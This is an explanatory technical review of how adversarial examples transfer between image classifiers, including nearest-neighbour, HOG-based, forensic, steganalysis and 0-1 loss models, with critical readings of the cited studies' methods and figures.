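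The robustness of a nearest-neighbour classifier depends partly on how densely its training points cover the data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell suppose that every point on the surface of a class is at least a distance r from the ideal boundary, which runs midway between the classes. They prove that the classifier withstands every perturbation up to ε if each such point has a training point of its own class within 2(r − ε). They tested this on two classes shaped as flat squares, with sides of 20 units, placed 2 units apart. The nearest-neighbour classifier made no errors under attack with 450 training points, while an adversarially trained network was less robust even with 6,498.

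Such coverage quickly becomes impractical as the intrinsic dimension rises. By their formula, a square needs about 200 grid points for every location to be within 1 unit of one, while a ten-dimensional cube with the same side length needs about 10¹⁵. The formula does not depend on the number of pixels, but few real image classes are likely to have an intrinsic dimension low enough for this guarantee to apply.

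Extra training points can also make the classifier easier to attack. Another image of the correct class may block an attack, as a′ did in the example, but another image of the wrong class gives the attacker a new point to move the input towards. Both Yang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues therefore delete as few training points as possible while ensuring that any two remaining points of different classes are at least a chosen distance apart. On halfmoon, this made the classifier more robust to both direct and substitute attacks. On MNIST, it lowered accuracy somewhat.

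### Nearest neighbours on learned features

Euclidean distance between pixels is a poor measure of similarity for most photographs, so some classifiers look for neighbours in the values computed by a network's layers. Write f(x) for these values, or features. The condition for changing the label has the same form as before:

(f(x + d) − f(x)) · (f(b) − f(a)) > ½ (‖f(x) − f(b)‖² − ‖f(x) − f(a)‖²)

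An attack on the network is now much more likely to satisfy this condition, because the attack works by changing these features. Suppose that f is the last layer before the output, where the network computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features. To change the label from A to B, the attack must move the features in the general direction of w_B − w_A, the difference between the two classes' weights. If the network classifies both a and b correctly, f(b) − f(a) also has a positive component in that direction. Brightening a pixel that is dark in both classes is no longer wasted, provided that it moves the features the right way.

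By this argument, nearest-neighbour classifiers should lose much of their resistance when they share features with the source. Some examples may still fail to transfer, because the change in features may be too small or another training image of the correct class may remain closest. If the features come from a different network, success also depends on whether the example transfers between the two networks.

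Sitawarin and Wagner directly attacked three classifiers on MNIST that search for nearest neighbours among a neural network's features. Deep kNN finds neighbours at every layer of a network and adds up their votes, and their version used 75 neighbours at each of four layers. A simpler variant uses only the last layer before the output. The third, by Dubey and colleagues, combines averaged features from several layers and compresses them before searching for neighbours. The exact method for pixels does not work on these classifiers, because a flat boundary in feature space is generally curved in pixel space. The attack instead uses backpropagation to find pixel changes that bring the image's features closer to those of selected training images from another class.

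All three classifiers could look robust against weaker attacks, but under a stronger attack none appeared more robust than an adversarially trained network. The attacker in these tests knew the network, the training images and the number of neighbours, so the tests did not measure transfer. One could test the prediction by crafting adversarial examples on the network that supplies the features and on a separately trained network, then comparing how often each set fools a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses those features and one that uses pixels.

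Nearest-neighbour classifiers can become less resistant to transferred adversarial examples even when their features don't come from a neural network. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) reports that adversarial examples from a neural network reduced the accuracy of classifiers using hand-designed image descriptors, including nearest-neighbour classifiers, with relative drops of 16.6% to 59.1%.

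## Classifiers built on hand-designed image features

Most of the classical models in the image experiments so far took raw pixels as input. Before neural networks dominated image recognition, designers usually gave such models a shorter description of the image, calculated by fixed rules. This calculation might remove an adversarial perturbation before it reaches the classifier. Some defences already rely on classical models to resist attacks crafted on networks. *Adversarial-Aware Deep Learning System Based on a Secondary Classical Machine Learning Verification* (2023), for example, adds a random forest as a second check because images crafted on one network also fooled other networks.

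In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (January 2026), Hsain and colleagues tested classifiers built on a common hand-designed feature, the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG). They attacked the same images they had used to train the classifiers, so part of the reported loss of accuracy may come from disrupted memorisation rather than transfer.

### How HOG describes an image

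HOG records the strength and direction of edges in each part of an image. The calculation has four steps:

1. At each pixel, subtract the brightness of the left neighbour from that of the right, and do the same for the neighbours above and below. The two differences give the strength and direction of the change in brightness.
2. Divide the image into square cells, for example of 8 by 8 pixels.
3. Within each cell, sort the pixels into bins by direction, for example six bins of 30 degrees each, and add up the strengths in each bin. Opposite directions share a bin.
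4. Group neighbouring cells into blocks and divide each block's totals by their combined L2 length, which reduces the effect of contrast.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, which gives 3,072 values. With the example settings and blocks of a single cell, HOG reduces these to 16 × 6 = 96 numbers. Many different pixel patterns produce the same 96 numbers, and an edge can shift slightly within its cell or turn slightly within its orientation bin with little effect on them. HOG might therefore have filtered out the perturbation.

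Faint edges are much less stable than strong ones. An attack with ε = 4/255 can change the difference between the two neighbours on opposite sides of a pixel by 8/255, or about 0.031, by brightening one and darkening the other. If the horizontal difference was 0.5 and the vertical difference 0, changing both by this amount can weaken the edge by 6% and turn it by 4 degrees, which leaves it in the same orientation bin. If the horizontal difference was only 0.02, the same attack can turn the edge by 110 degrees and make it two-thirds stronger.

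Blocks of one cell make this worse, because dividing a nearly flat cell's totals by their own length scales its faint pattern up to the size of a strong edge elsewhere. In a larger block, a strong edge in one cell keeps the normalized totals of its flat neighbours small.

### The experiment and its results

The source model was VGG16, a convolutional network that labelled 98% of the unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to about 18% under FGSM and 1% under PGD. The targets were four classical classifiers and a small neural network, all using HOG features. Seven of the eight experimental settings used a perturbation budget of 4/255 and varied HOG's cell size, number of directions and block size. The eighth repeated the first with a budget of 8/255.

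Clean accuracy was highest with blocks of 3 by 3 cells. The table gives the results for that setting and for AlexNet, an older convolutional network that works directly on pixels.

| Target | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD | Share of accuracy lost under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SVM on HOG | 86.2% | 59.8% | 73.0% | 31% |
| Nearest neighbours on HOG (k = 3) | 71.6% | 59.7% | 65.2% | 17% |
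| Linear SVM on HOG | 49.7% | 36.1% | 42.8% | 27% |
| Decision tree on HOG | 41.2% | 20.2% | 24.7% | 51% |
| Small network on HOG | 64.8% | 45.2% | 53.2% | 30% |
| AlexNet on pixels | 90% | 77% | 83% | 14% |

Other settings did worse. With cells of 6 by 6 pixels and single-cell blocks, FGSM cut the kernel SVM's accuracy from 78.0% to 31.9%. With 8-by-8 cells and a perturbation size of 8/255, the SVM's accuracy fell from 74.3% to 13.2%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Hsain and colleagues conclude that HOG gives no inherent protection and that adversarial vulnerability is a fundamental property of image classifiers.

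### Memorised images

The kernel SVM had memorised many of its training images. With single-cell blocks, it labelled 74.3% of them correctly, but its accuracy in cross-validation, which tests a model on images left out of its training, was only 33.4%. FGSM at 4/255 reduced accuracy on the training images from 74.3% to 31.0%. A perturbation that only removed the benefit of memorisation would be expected to reduce it to about 33.4%, so this effect could account for about 41 of the 43 points lost. The estimate is rough because cross-validation trains each model on fewer images, but it leaves little clear evidence of transfer to the kernel SVM at 4/255.

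The same problem affects the nearest-neighbour classifier differently, because its stored images still included the unaltered original of every attacked image. If the original remained one of the three closest stored images, it gave the altered image one correct vote. New images would have no stored original, so the 17% loss is a poor guide to how the classifier would do on them. The condition for changing a nearest-neighbour label applies here to HOG values, but a stored point of the correct class is unusually close.

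The linear SVM gives better evidence. With 96 features and ten classes, it has fewer than 1,000 parameters, too few to memorise thousands of images. FGSM still reduced its accuracy from 42.0% to 27.4% at 4/255 and from 41.2% to 17.7% at 8/255. The decision tree can't have memorised much either, since it labelled only 35.2% of its training images correctly at the same HOG setting, whereas a fully grown tree would label nearly all of them correctly. Its accuracy fell to 20.8% at 4/255 and 14.9% at 8/255. HOG did not protect these two models from the altered images, although random changes might have harmed them too.

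Memorisation also complicates the paper's finding that larger blocks made the classifiers more robust. As the blocks grew from one cell to 3 by 3, the share of accuracy kept under FGSM rose from 42% to 69% for the kernel SVM, but only from 65% to 73% for the linear SVM, and it fell from 59% to 49% for the tree. The paper says every classifier had its highest retention with 3-by-3 blocks, but its own figures for the tree contradict this. Hsain and colleagues suggest that larger blocks smooth out the perturbation. However, the larger blocks also raise the number of features from 96 to 216, which may help a flexible classifier keep recognising images it has memorised.

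The size of the perturbations is also in doubt. The paper supports its claim that they were imperceptible with an average cosine similarity of 0.83 between original and altered images at a limit of 8/255. For images of ordinary brightness, a change of at most 8/255 per pixel should leave the similarity above 0.99. A similarity of 0.83 requires a perturbation whose L2 norm is at least 0.56 times that of the image. For a typical photograph, that is roughly nine times the stated limit. Either the perturbations were larger than stated or the similarity was calculated from something other than the ordinary pixel values.

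Hsain and colleagues used one source model and one dataset, and ran each test once. Two of their settings have identical HOG parameters, so the clean scores should match, but the small network scored 48.5% in one and 42.0% in the other. Differences of a few points between settings may therefore be due to chance, at least for that network.

### Separating lost memorisation from transfer

A better test would train the HOG classifiers on some images, attack others, and include random noise of the same size as the attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* defines a suitable kind of noise that randomly adds or subtracts ε at each pixel. Apart from clipping, this noise has the same L∞ and L2 norms as an FGSM perturbation.

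Suppose the kernel SVM labelled 33% of new images correctly, 29% after random noise was added and 15% after FGSM. Of the 18 points lost, four would be due to general fragility and the other 14 to the specific pattern computed from VGG16's gradient. Repeating the test on the training images would measure memorisation as the additional accuracy lost to noise there, compared with new images.

HOG is sensitive to texture, and random noise may differ in texture from an FGSM perturbation. A second control would be to add the FGSM perturbation computed for a different photograph. This keeps the texture but removes the connection to the image being classified.

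### Why FGSM did more damage than PGD

FGSM reduced accuracy more than PGD in all 32 combinations of classical classifier and HOG setting, and in all eight tests of the small network. Hsain and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the usual order, in which PGD is the stronger attack on neural networks. They suggest that PGD exploits high-level features specific to VGG16, which HOG discards, while FGSM directly corrupts the edges that HOG measures.

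That usual order applies to white-box attacks. FGSM also transferred better to AlexNet, which doesn't use HOG, and to the forest that classified Windows programs. "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" found the same in 2016 among four similar ImageNet networks with a budget of 16/255. The conditional transfer rate was 47–59% for FGSM and 30–46% for a basic iterative attack much like PGD. The raw rates were closer, at 45–55% and 40–51%. The paper suggested overfitting to the source's parameters as a possible cause but did not test it.

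The 2026 results offer little support for an explanation specific to HOG. If HOG removed what PGD had exploited, PGD's accuracy drop should have been smaller relative to FGSM's on the HOG classifiers than on AlexNet. PGD lowered AlexNet's accuracy by about 7 points and FGSM by about 13, so PGD's drop was roughly 54% of FGSM's. With 3-by-3 blocks, the ratio was 50% for the kernel SVM, 51% for the linear SVM, 54% for nearest neighbours, 59% for the small network and 79% for the tree.

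Another plausible explanation for PGD's weaker transfer is that it changes the image less. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, attacked a ResNet-50 with FGSM and its iterative form, then tested the examples on other networks. With few steps, the iterative attack produced a smaller L2 change than FGSM and transferred worse. With more steps, both the L2 size and the transfer rate rose, and the iterative attack eventually overtook FGSM. If too many steps had caused overfitting, the transfer rate would have fallen. But L2 size can't be the whole explanation, because the iterative attack could then never have beaten FGSM.

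An experimenter could apply the same approach to HOG by varying the number of PGD steps, scaling the FGSM and PGD perturbations to equal L2 size, and measuring how far each moves the HOG values and how often it changes the labels. If PGD still changed fewer labels at equal size and moved the HOG values less, that would support Hsain and colleagues' explanation.

### Detecting altered photographs

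In *Analysis of adversarial attacks against CNN-based image forgery detectors*, Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues (2018) trained forensic detectors to recognise blurring, JPEG compression, median filtering (which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood) and resizing. They took the training patches from six cameras and the test patches from three others.

The hand-designed detector used SPAM features, which describe the fine texture of an image. The method filters out the smooth content, rounds what remains to five levels, and counts how often each sequence of four neighbouring values occurs. An SVM classifies the counts. Gragnaniello and colleagues generated the adversarial examples on a small convolutional network, a network designed to reproduce and refine the SPAM features, and Xception, a much deeper network. They used FGSM to move every pixel by one grey level out of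 255, the smallest change that survives rounding to whole grey levels.

The table shows the share of manipulated patches that the SPAM detector still caught.

| Manipulation | Before the attack | Small network as source | SPAM-based network as source | Xception as source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong blur | 100% | 0.2% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 100% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| Median filter, 7 × 7 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
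| Enlargement by 50% | 100% | 0.02% | 18.8% | 11.6% |
| Slight blur | 99.1% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 26.3% |
| Slight JPEG compression | 88.3% | 0.3% | 0.02% | 2.2% |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 | 99.8% | 86.7% | 92.3% | 99.8% |
| Enlargement by 1% | 99.3% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 14.2% |

Memorisation cannot explain such large losses on photographs from new cameras. The design shared by SPAM and the second network does not explain them either, because examples from the other two sources were also very effective. The hand-designed features were sometimes easier to fool than a deep network. With the small network as the source, Xception still detected 3% to 18% of the blurred, compressed or resized patches, while SPAM detected at most 1.4%.

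Random noise might have produced much of the same effect. The SPAM filter combines four neighbouring pixels with weights 1, −3, 3 and −1, so randomly adding or subtracting one grey level at each pixel typically changes its output by about 4.5 levels (√20). Blurring and compression remove fine variation, and any noise puts some back. The experiment didn't test random noise and attacked only manipulated patches, so it doesn't show whether the detector would call almost any noisy patch untouched.

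The median-filter results are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because the detector still recognised the filter's effects even though the filter also removes fine variation. Gragnaniello and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack exploits weaknesses in particular detectors and does not restore the texture of an untouched photograph.

### Finding hidden messages

Steganography hides a message inside an ordinary file, and steganalysis tries to detect it. *CNN Based Adversarial Embedding with Minimum Alteration for Image Steganography* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that hides messages in JPEG images by slightly changing the images' coefficients. It uses the gradient of a convolutional detector to favour changes that make the detector more likely to classify the image as having no hidden message. The method starts with ordinary embedding,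 then uses the gradient to guide changes to a growing share of the coefficients, in steps of 10%, until the detector misses the message.

The images were also tested on two detectors that use hand-designed features. GFR uses 17,000 features from filters that respond to texture at different angles and scales, and DCTR uses 8,000 features based on the patterns from which JPEG builds an image. Each passes its features to an ensemble of linear classifiers. All three detectors were trained on 250,000 images and their message-carrying versions, and tested on 100,000 others. The table gives results for messages of 0.4 bits per nonzero coefficient, excluding the coefficients that encode average brightness. Total error is the average of the missed-message rate and the false-alarm rate.

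| Detector | Messages missed, ordinary embedding | Messages missed, adversarial embedding | Total error, ordinary | Total error, adversarial | Total error, adversarial, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (source) | 18.7% | 99.6% | 18.1% | 58.5% | 25.8% |
| GFR | 29.1% | 38.9% | 30.4% | 35.3% | 34.2% |
| DCTR | 36.4% | 40.2% | 36.2% | 38.1% | 37.9% |

The attack transferred weakly to the hand-designed detectors, raising their rates of missed messages by 9.8 and 3.8 points, compared with 80.9 on the source. The attack stops as soon as it fools the source, which probably limits transfer, as it did for Szegedy and colleagues' smallest perturbations.

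The small rises are nevertheless better evidence of transfer than the much larger losses in the HOG study. The test images were new, and the adversarial method was compared with ordinary embedding of a message of the same length. Both detectors missed more messages even though the adversarial method changed more coefficients, which would normally make a message easier to detect. With 100,000 test images, sampling error is a fraction of a point.

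Retraining on adversarial images removed about four-fifths of the rise in total error for the network, but only about a fifth for GFR and a tenth for DCTR. Most of the effect on the hand-designed detectors therefore did not come from a badly placed boundary that new training data could correct. Tang and colleagues suggest that fooling a strong network also preserves some of the original image's statistics, which leaves other detectors less evidence of the message.

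## Accurate models that do not share adversarial examples

Resistance to transfer has so far been partial, or has depended on the attack's size and direction. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested the hypothesis that if two models are accurate at the same task and both are easy to fool directly, adversarial examples crafted on one will transfer to the other. If this were true, no model could resist transferred examples without also resisting white-box attacks. Their measurements on digits and malware support the hypothesis for several pairs of models, but the researchers also built a dataset on which it fails.

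### Counting adversarial directions

The input gradient gives the most damaging direction for a small step, but other directions also work if they are close enough to it. Tramèr and colleagues counted how many mutually perpendicular directions lead to a wrong label. If a step of length ε succeeds whenever the cosine of its angle with the gradient is at least c, the largest number of such directions is 1/c², rounded down. This is because the squared cosines between the gradient and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. With c = 0.5, for example, there are four directions, each at 60 degrees to the gradient. The researchers placed the directions at equal angles to the gradient, tested each one on the model, and repeated this for different values of c to find the largest successful set.

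The table gives averages per MNIST image for two pairs of networks, with an L2 budget of 5. The transfer rate is for a single gradient step and excludes images that either model misclassified before the attack, as well as attacks that failed on the source model.

| Pair of networks | Directions that fool the source | Directions that also fool the target | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 94% |
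| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 69% |

The fully connected networks shared about 25 adversarial directions, or 56% of those found on the source model. The convolutional networks shared only 15%, even though most single-step examples still transferred between them.

The figure of 25 depends on the budget ε. If the loss is linear and the boundary lies a distance d away along the gradient, the count is (ε/d)², so halving the budget divides the count by four. A budget of 5 is also large for MNIST, where some digits of different classes are less than 5 apart.

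Tramèr and colleagues also tested random mixtures of the directions, which fooled the fully connected source model 99% of the time and its target model 89% of the time. The mixtures presumably used positive weights, since reversing a direction would lower the loss. A positive mixture of many directions arranged around the gradient points much closer to the gradient than any one of them does, which makes the high rates less surprising.

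On the Drebin malware data, Tramèr and colleagues looked for non-overlapping sets of up to ten features that would fool a network when flipped. They found an average of 42 such sets per app, of which 22 also fooled a second network. Flipping ten random features caused no more errors than leaving the app unchanged, so a general sensitivity to changes does not explain this result.

### How close the boundaries are

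Tramèr and colleagues measured how far apart the decision boundaries of logistic regression, a linear SVM and a network lie, though they did not count shared directions for linear models. They moved in a straight line from each MNIST test image, in steps of 0.05, until each model's predicted label changed. They used three directions: towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest test image of another class, and towards a random input that the model assigns to another class.

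For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the image, whichever direction was measured. For example, when an image was moved towards one of another class, logistic regression changed its label after about 4 units on average, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 unit from that point. The exception was the SVM's adversarial directions, in which the gaps between its boundary and the others were much larger. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the SVM training a separate classifier for each digit.

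The two networks' decision boundaries were on average 0.32 apart in the adversarial direction, compared with a distance of 1.64 from the image to the source's boundary. On average, an attacker would need to go only about 20% past the source's boundary to reach the target's. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that scaling up minimum-distortion examples greatly increased transfer. Adversarial training of the target widened the gap to 0.63, but a perturbation of length 5 could still cross both boundaries.

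### Moving inputs along the difference between class means

Some perturbations transfer even though no source model was used to make them. Suppose two classes are of equal size, and let δ be half the difference between their average inputs. A linear classifier with weights w and labels y of +1 and −1 has an average margin of w·δ, because the bias cancels between the two classes. Moving every input a distance t in the direction from its own class's mean to the other's lowers each margin by t(w·δ)/‖δ‖. At t = ‖δ‖, the average margin is zero, whatever the weights. Any linear classifier with a positive average margin is therefore vulnerable to the same shift, which is small when the class means are close together.

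A quadratic model or a network can be written as a linear classifier on computed features. Tramèr and colleagues give two conditions for the shift to fool such a model. First, the final weights must point broadly along the difference between the class means in feature space. Call the cosine between them Δ. Second, shifting the input must move the features mainly towards the other class's mean. If a is the average movement in that direction and b the average movement sideways, both measured in units of half the distance between the feature means, their theorem requires

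a ≥ 1 + b(1 − Δ)/Δ

It also requires Δ to be much larger than the model's error rate, and then guarantees only that the shift fools the model on some inputs.

The proof wrongly assumes that the weights' cosine with a sideways direction is at most 1 − Δ. A unit vector with perpendicular components of 0.6 and 0.8 violates this limit, and the correct one is √(1 − Δ²). For the quadratic model in the paper's experiment, with Δ = 0.51, the correction raises the factor multiplying b from 0.96 to 1.69. The claim that every accurate pair of linear and quadratic classifiers for this task shares adversarial examples therefore needs a stricter check than the paper's.

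The experiment doesn't depend on the theorem. It shifted MNIST 3s and 7s by a vector of L2 length 4. The digits stayed easy to read, though some images showed a faint "ghost" of the other digit.

| Model | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, shifted | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 |

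A shift of length 4, spread evenly, changes each pixel by about 0.14. Even larger random noise did little harm to Szegedy and colleagues' sigmoid networks, so the harm probably came mostly from the shift's direction. The convolutional network, which resisted best, was also the only model whose features failed the theorem's second condition. On Drebin, a similar shift that changed fewer than 10 of 1,000 features on average reduced a linear model's accuracy to 65% and a network's to 72%.

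### A pattern that a linear model cannot use

The counterexample uses the same 3s and 7s with an added pattern that predicts the label perfectly but that a linear model cannot use. Tramèr and colleagues let pixels take negative values and changed two pixels in the centre of each image so that they have the same sign in 7s and opposite signs in 3s, which is an exclusive-or (XOR) rule. Neither pixel alone nor any weighted sum of the two predicts the class, but their product does.

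Four points with three features reproduce the effect. Let s stand for the ordinary evidence about the digit, and u and v for the two added pixels:

- 7s: (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1)
- 3s: (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1)

A linear model can use the sign of s, and a quadratic model can use the sign of uv. Both label all four points correctly. The table shows what happens to the 7 at (1, 1, 1).

| Change | Altered point (s, u, v) | Linear score, s | Quadratic score, uv |
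|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 1) | 1, correct | 1, correct |
| Lower s by 1.2 | (−0.2, 1, 1) | −0.2, wrong | 1, correct |
| Lower u by 1.2 | (1, −0.2, 1) | 1, correct | −0.2, wrong |
| Reverse both u and v | (1, −1, −1) | 1, correct | 1, correct |
| Lower s and u by 1.2 | (−0.2, −0.2, 1) | −0.2, wrong | −0.2, wrong |

The two gradients at this point are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), so their alignment is zero. The class means differ only in s, so shifting an input along the difference between the means fools only the linear model.

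On the ordinary 3s and 7s, more than 60% of gradient-based examples with an L2 norm of 4 transferred between a linear and a quadratic model. Tramèr and colleagues report that with the pattern added, both models were still easy to fool, but neither one's adversarial examples fooled the other. An attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both. They describe the attack on the quadratic model as flipping the sign of the two centre pixels, but flipping both leaves their product unchanged, so the attack must flip only one.

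The counterexample works only if the quadratic model relies almost entirely on the pattern. Suppose it instead uses s + uv, which also labels all four points correctly. Its gradient at (1, 1, 1) is (1, 1, 1), so a gradient attack lowers all three features equally. Lowering each by 1.1 fools both models, so this attack transfers from the quadratic model to the linear one. Lowering s alone by 1.2 still fools only the linear model, so that attack does not transfer to the quadratic one.

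Charles and colleagues' three-point example likewise has a linear model and a network that depend on different coordinates. Tramèr and colleagues' version uses images and a trained quadratic model, but the pattern is still artificial. They leave open whether any real dataset has this property. They also note that an attacker who can copy the target closely enough by querying it can still exploit its weaknesses.

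### Training on the number of errors

Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020), in *On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models*, looked for a similar separation on real images by changing the loss. The 0-1 loss is the number of training errors. SVMs minimise the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where f(x) is the score, so a badly wrong score adds more to the loss than a slightly wrong one. An outlier can therefore pull an SVM's boundary away from the position that gives the fewest errors.

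Suppose that inputs have one feature. Ten negative points lie at 0 and one at 3. Ten positive points lie at 4, and one positive outlier lies at −6.

| Score | Boundary | Errors | Total hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x − 7 | 3.5 | 1 (the outlier) | 20 |
| 0.5x − 1 | 2 | 2 (the outlier and the point at 3) | 6.5 |

The second score has the lowest possible hinge loss. The 0-1 loss is lower for the first score, or for any other with a boundary between 3 and 4. An attacker must move a positive point from 4 to below 3.5 to fool the first model, and to below 2 to fool the second. With more features, an outlier can also tilt the boundary, which changes the direction of the most efficient attack.

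Finding the boundary with the fewest errors is computationally hard, and the 0-1 loss has no useful gradient. Xue and colleagues started from random weights, tried changing a random selection of them one at a time, and kept the change that reduced errors most. They repeated this 1,000 times. They trained linear classifiers this way, along with networks with one hidden layer of 20 sign units, which output only +1 or −1. They compared these models with a linear SVM and a network with 20 sigmoid units.

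### Transfer between the two families

The main test used the first two classes of each dataset. Mini ImageNet is a set of ten ImageNet classes. The attack was a single FGSM-like step with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 0.0625 on the other datasets, except that the sign network needed a search over its hidden units. The table gives the target's accuracy on the altered images, so low accuracy means the attack transferred.

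| Dataset | Source | SVM | Sigmoid network | Linear 0-1 | Sign network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| | SVM | 11.9% | 40.4% | 8.1% | 43.5% |
| | Sigmoid network | 25.5% | 31% | 16.1% | 42.3% |
| | Linear 0-1 | 97% | 98.5% | 0% | 53.2% |
| | Sign network | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 82.2% | 88.7% | 81.1% | 84.2% |
| | SVM | 0% | 0.5% | 41.3% | 70.1% |
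| | Sigmoid network | 0% | 0.4% | 43.5% | 63.7% |
| | Linear 0-1 | 76% | 86% | 0.8% | 84.5% |
| | Sign network | 81.7% | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Mini ImageNet | None | 60.7% | 66.1% | 67.5% | 68.7% |
| | SVM | 0% | 21.2% | 54.9% | 53.8% |
| | Sigmoid network | 0.5% | 21.6% | 42% | 52.3% |
| | Linear 0-1 | 58.6% | 65% | 1% | 60.3% |
| | Sign network | 60.8% | 65.8% | 65.1% | 35.7% |

Adversarial examples transferred much better from the SVM to the linear 0-1 model than in the other direction. On MNIST, the SVM's examples fooled the linear 0-1 model slightly more often than they fooled the SVM itself. On CIFAR-10, they still halved the 0-1 model's accuracy. The linear 0-1 model's examples hardly affected the SVM or the sigmoid network on any dataset, although they almost always fooled the 0-1 model itself. On CIFAR-10 and Mini ImageNet, they also had little effect on the sign network.

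Xue and colleagues attribute the difference between datasets to outliers, which are probably rarer in MNIST. To test another explanation, they reduced every CIFAR-10 pixel to 0 or 1, to resemble MNIST's nearly black-and-white images. Transfer from the SVM to the linear 0-1 model became weaker, not stronger. But the 0-1 model's accuracy against attacks computed from its own weights also rose from 0.8% to 62.4%, so the change had made it harder to fool in general. Retraining both models without the suspected outliers would test the outlier explanation directly.

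Attacks through substitutes gave a similar pattern. When the substitute was a conventional network, an ensemble of 32 sign networks kept 58% accuracy on two CIFAR-10 classes, while an ensemble of sigmoid networks fell to 7%. On MNIST there was little difference. In *Defending against substitute model black box adversarial attacks with the 01 loss*, Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020) report that a 0-1 network had 34.6% accuracy under attack on street signs, compared with 24% for its logistic counterpart. On a face-detection task, the accuracies were 37.1% and 1.9%. The 0-1 networks still misclassified over 60% of the images in both cases.

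A linear 0-1 model was ineffective as a substitute, even against another linear 0-1 model. The two models agreed on most ordinary images but much less often on adversarial ones.

### The loss or the training method

Random weights could explain much of this even if outliers play no role. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if training keeps at most one change in each of 1,000 rounds, at least two-thirds of a linear model's weights stay at their random starting values. The contributions of these weights largely cancel out in smooth photographs. An FGSM step makes the contributions add up in the source model but has little effect on a model with different random weights. This explanation does not account for Xue and colleagues' finding that the substitute failed even when it and the target started from the same random seed, which should have given them many weights in common.

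*Gradient free sign activation zero one loss neural networks* (Xue, 2021) provides a better test because it includes networks that use the ordinary cross-entropy loss but are trained in the same way, one weight at a time. The experiments covered all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with eight networks of each kind for each pair, and used a PGD attack with ε = 16/255. The fourth column of the table gives each network's accuracy on adversarial examples made for other networks of its kind, averaged over the 45 pairs. The last column covers only aeroplanes and cars, and gives the accuracy of the eight networks voting together on examples made for the ordinary ReLU networks.

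| Loss | Hidden units | Training | Accuracy on examples from the same kind | Accuracy on examples from ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | ReLU | Backpropagation | 3.4% | 0.4% (white-box) |
| Cross-entropy | Sign | Backpropagation, approximate gradient | 4.0% | 0.45% |
| Cross-entropy | ReLU | One weight at a time | 68.0% | 3.7% |
| 0-1 | Sign | One weight at a time | 76.4% | 66.5% |

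Changing only the training method raised accuracy on adversarial examples from the same kind of network from 3.4% to 68.0%. Switching to the 0-1 loss and sign units added another 8 percentage points. The training method therefore accounts for most of the failure of adversarial examples to transfer between separately trained 0-1 networks. On all 45 pairs of classes in STL-10, a set of larger photographs, the cross-entropy networks trained one weight at a time were more accurate on each other's adversarial examples than the 0-1 networks were on theirs.

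The results in the last column, for transfer from ordinary networks, are different. Gradient-free training alone gave almost no protection, and neither did sign units alone. Only the networks that combined both with the 0-1 loss resisted. Xue's results for birds and aeroplanes show the same pattern. Because no network combined sign units and gradient-free training with cross-entropy, the experiment can't separate the effect of the loss from that of combining the other two. The resistance was partial: over all 45 pairs, ordinary networks' examples reduced the 0-1 ensembles' average accuracy from 83% to 59%.

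These advantages did not carry over well to convolutional networks. Ensembles trained partly with the 0-1 loss averaged 94.7% accuracy on unaltered images but only 22% on adversarial examples from ordinary convolutional networks. Xue concludes that the 0-1 loss does not protect convolutional networks against this kind of transfer.

### Stronger attacks

Weak attacks explain some of the 2020 results. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their attack on the sign network may not have been the strongest, since the network still correctly labelled 69.5% of the adversarial examples made to fool it on MNIST and 66.9% on CIFAR-10. That those examples failed to fool other models is therefore weak evidence that the models have different weaknesses.

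The 2021 attack was much stronger. On birds and deer, PGD reduced each 0-1 network to at most 0.4% accuracy, yet the other seven networks still labelled 53% to 71% of the same altered images correctly. The eight networks voting together scored only 66.7% on unaltered images of this pair, so the examples had little effect beyond the network they were made for.

That independence helps protect an ensemble, because fooling one network does not fool the others. *Accuracy of white box and black box adversarial attacks* (2023) reports that 0-1 ensembles kept 31% accuracy on average under PGD, while the other three kinds fell to nearly 0%, and attributes this difference to the 0-1 loss. But a sign unit's output is constant except where it jumps, so PGD must approximate its gradient, and a poor approximation could make the ensemble look more robust than it is.

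Xue also used HopSkipJump, an attack that avoids this problem because it needs only the predicted labels. It searches for the smallest L2 change that alters the label. Over the 45 pairs, the published medians for this change average 1.05 for the 0-1 ensembles and 0.90 for the ordinary ones. The 0-1 ensembles' boundaries were only slightly farther from the images, so much of their advantage under PGD probably reflects the difficulty of using gradients against them. Even under PGD, the accuracy of the convolutional 0-1 ensembles fell to an average of 9%.

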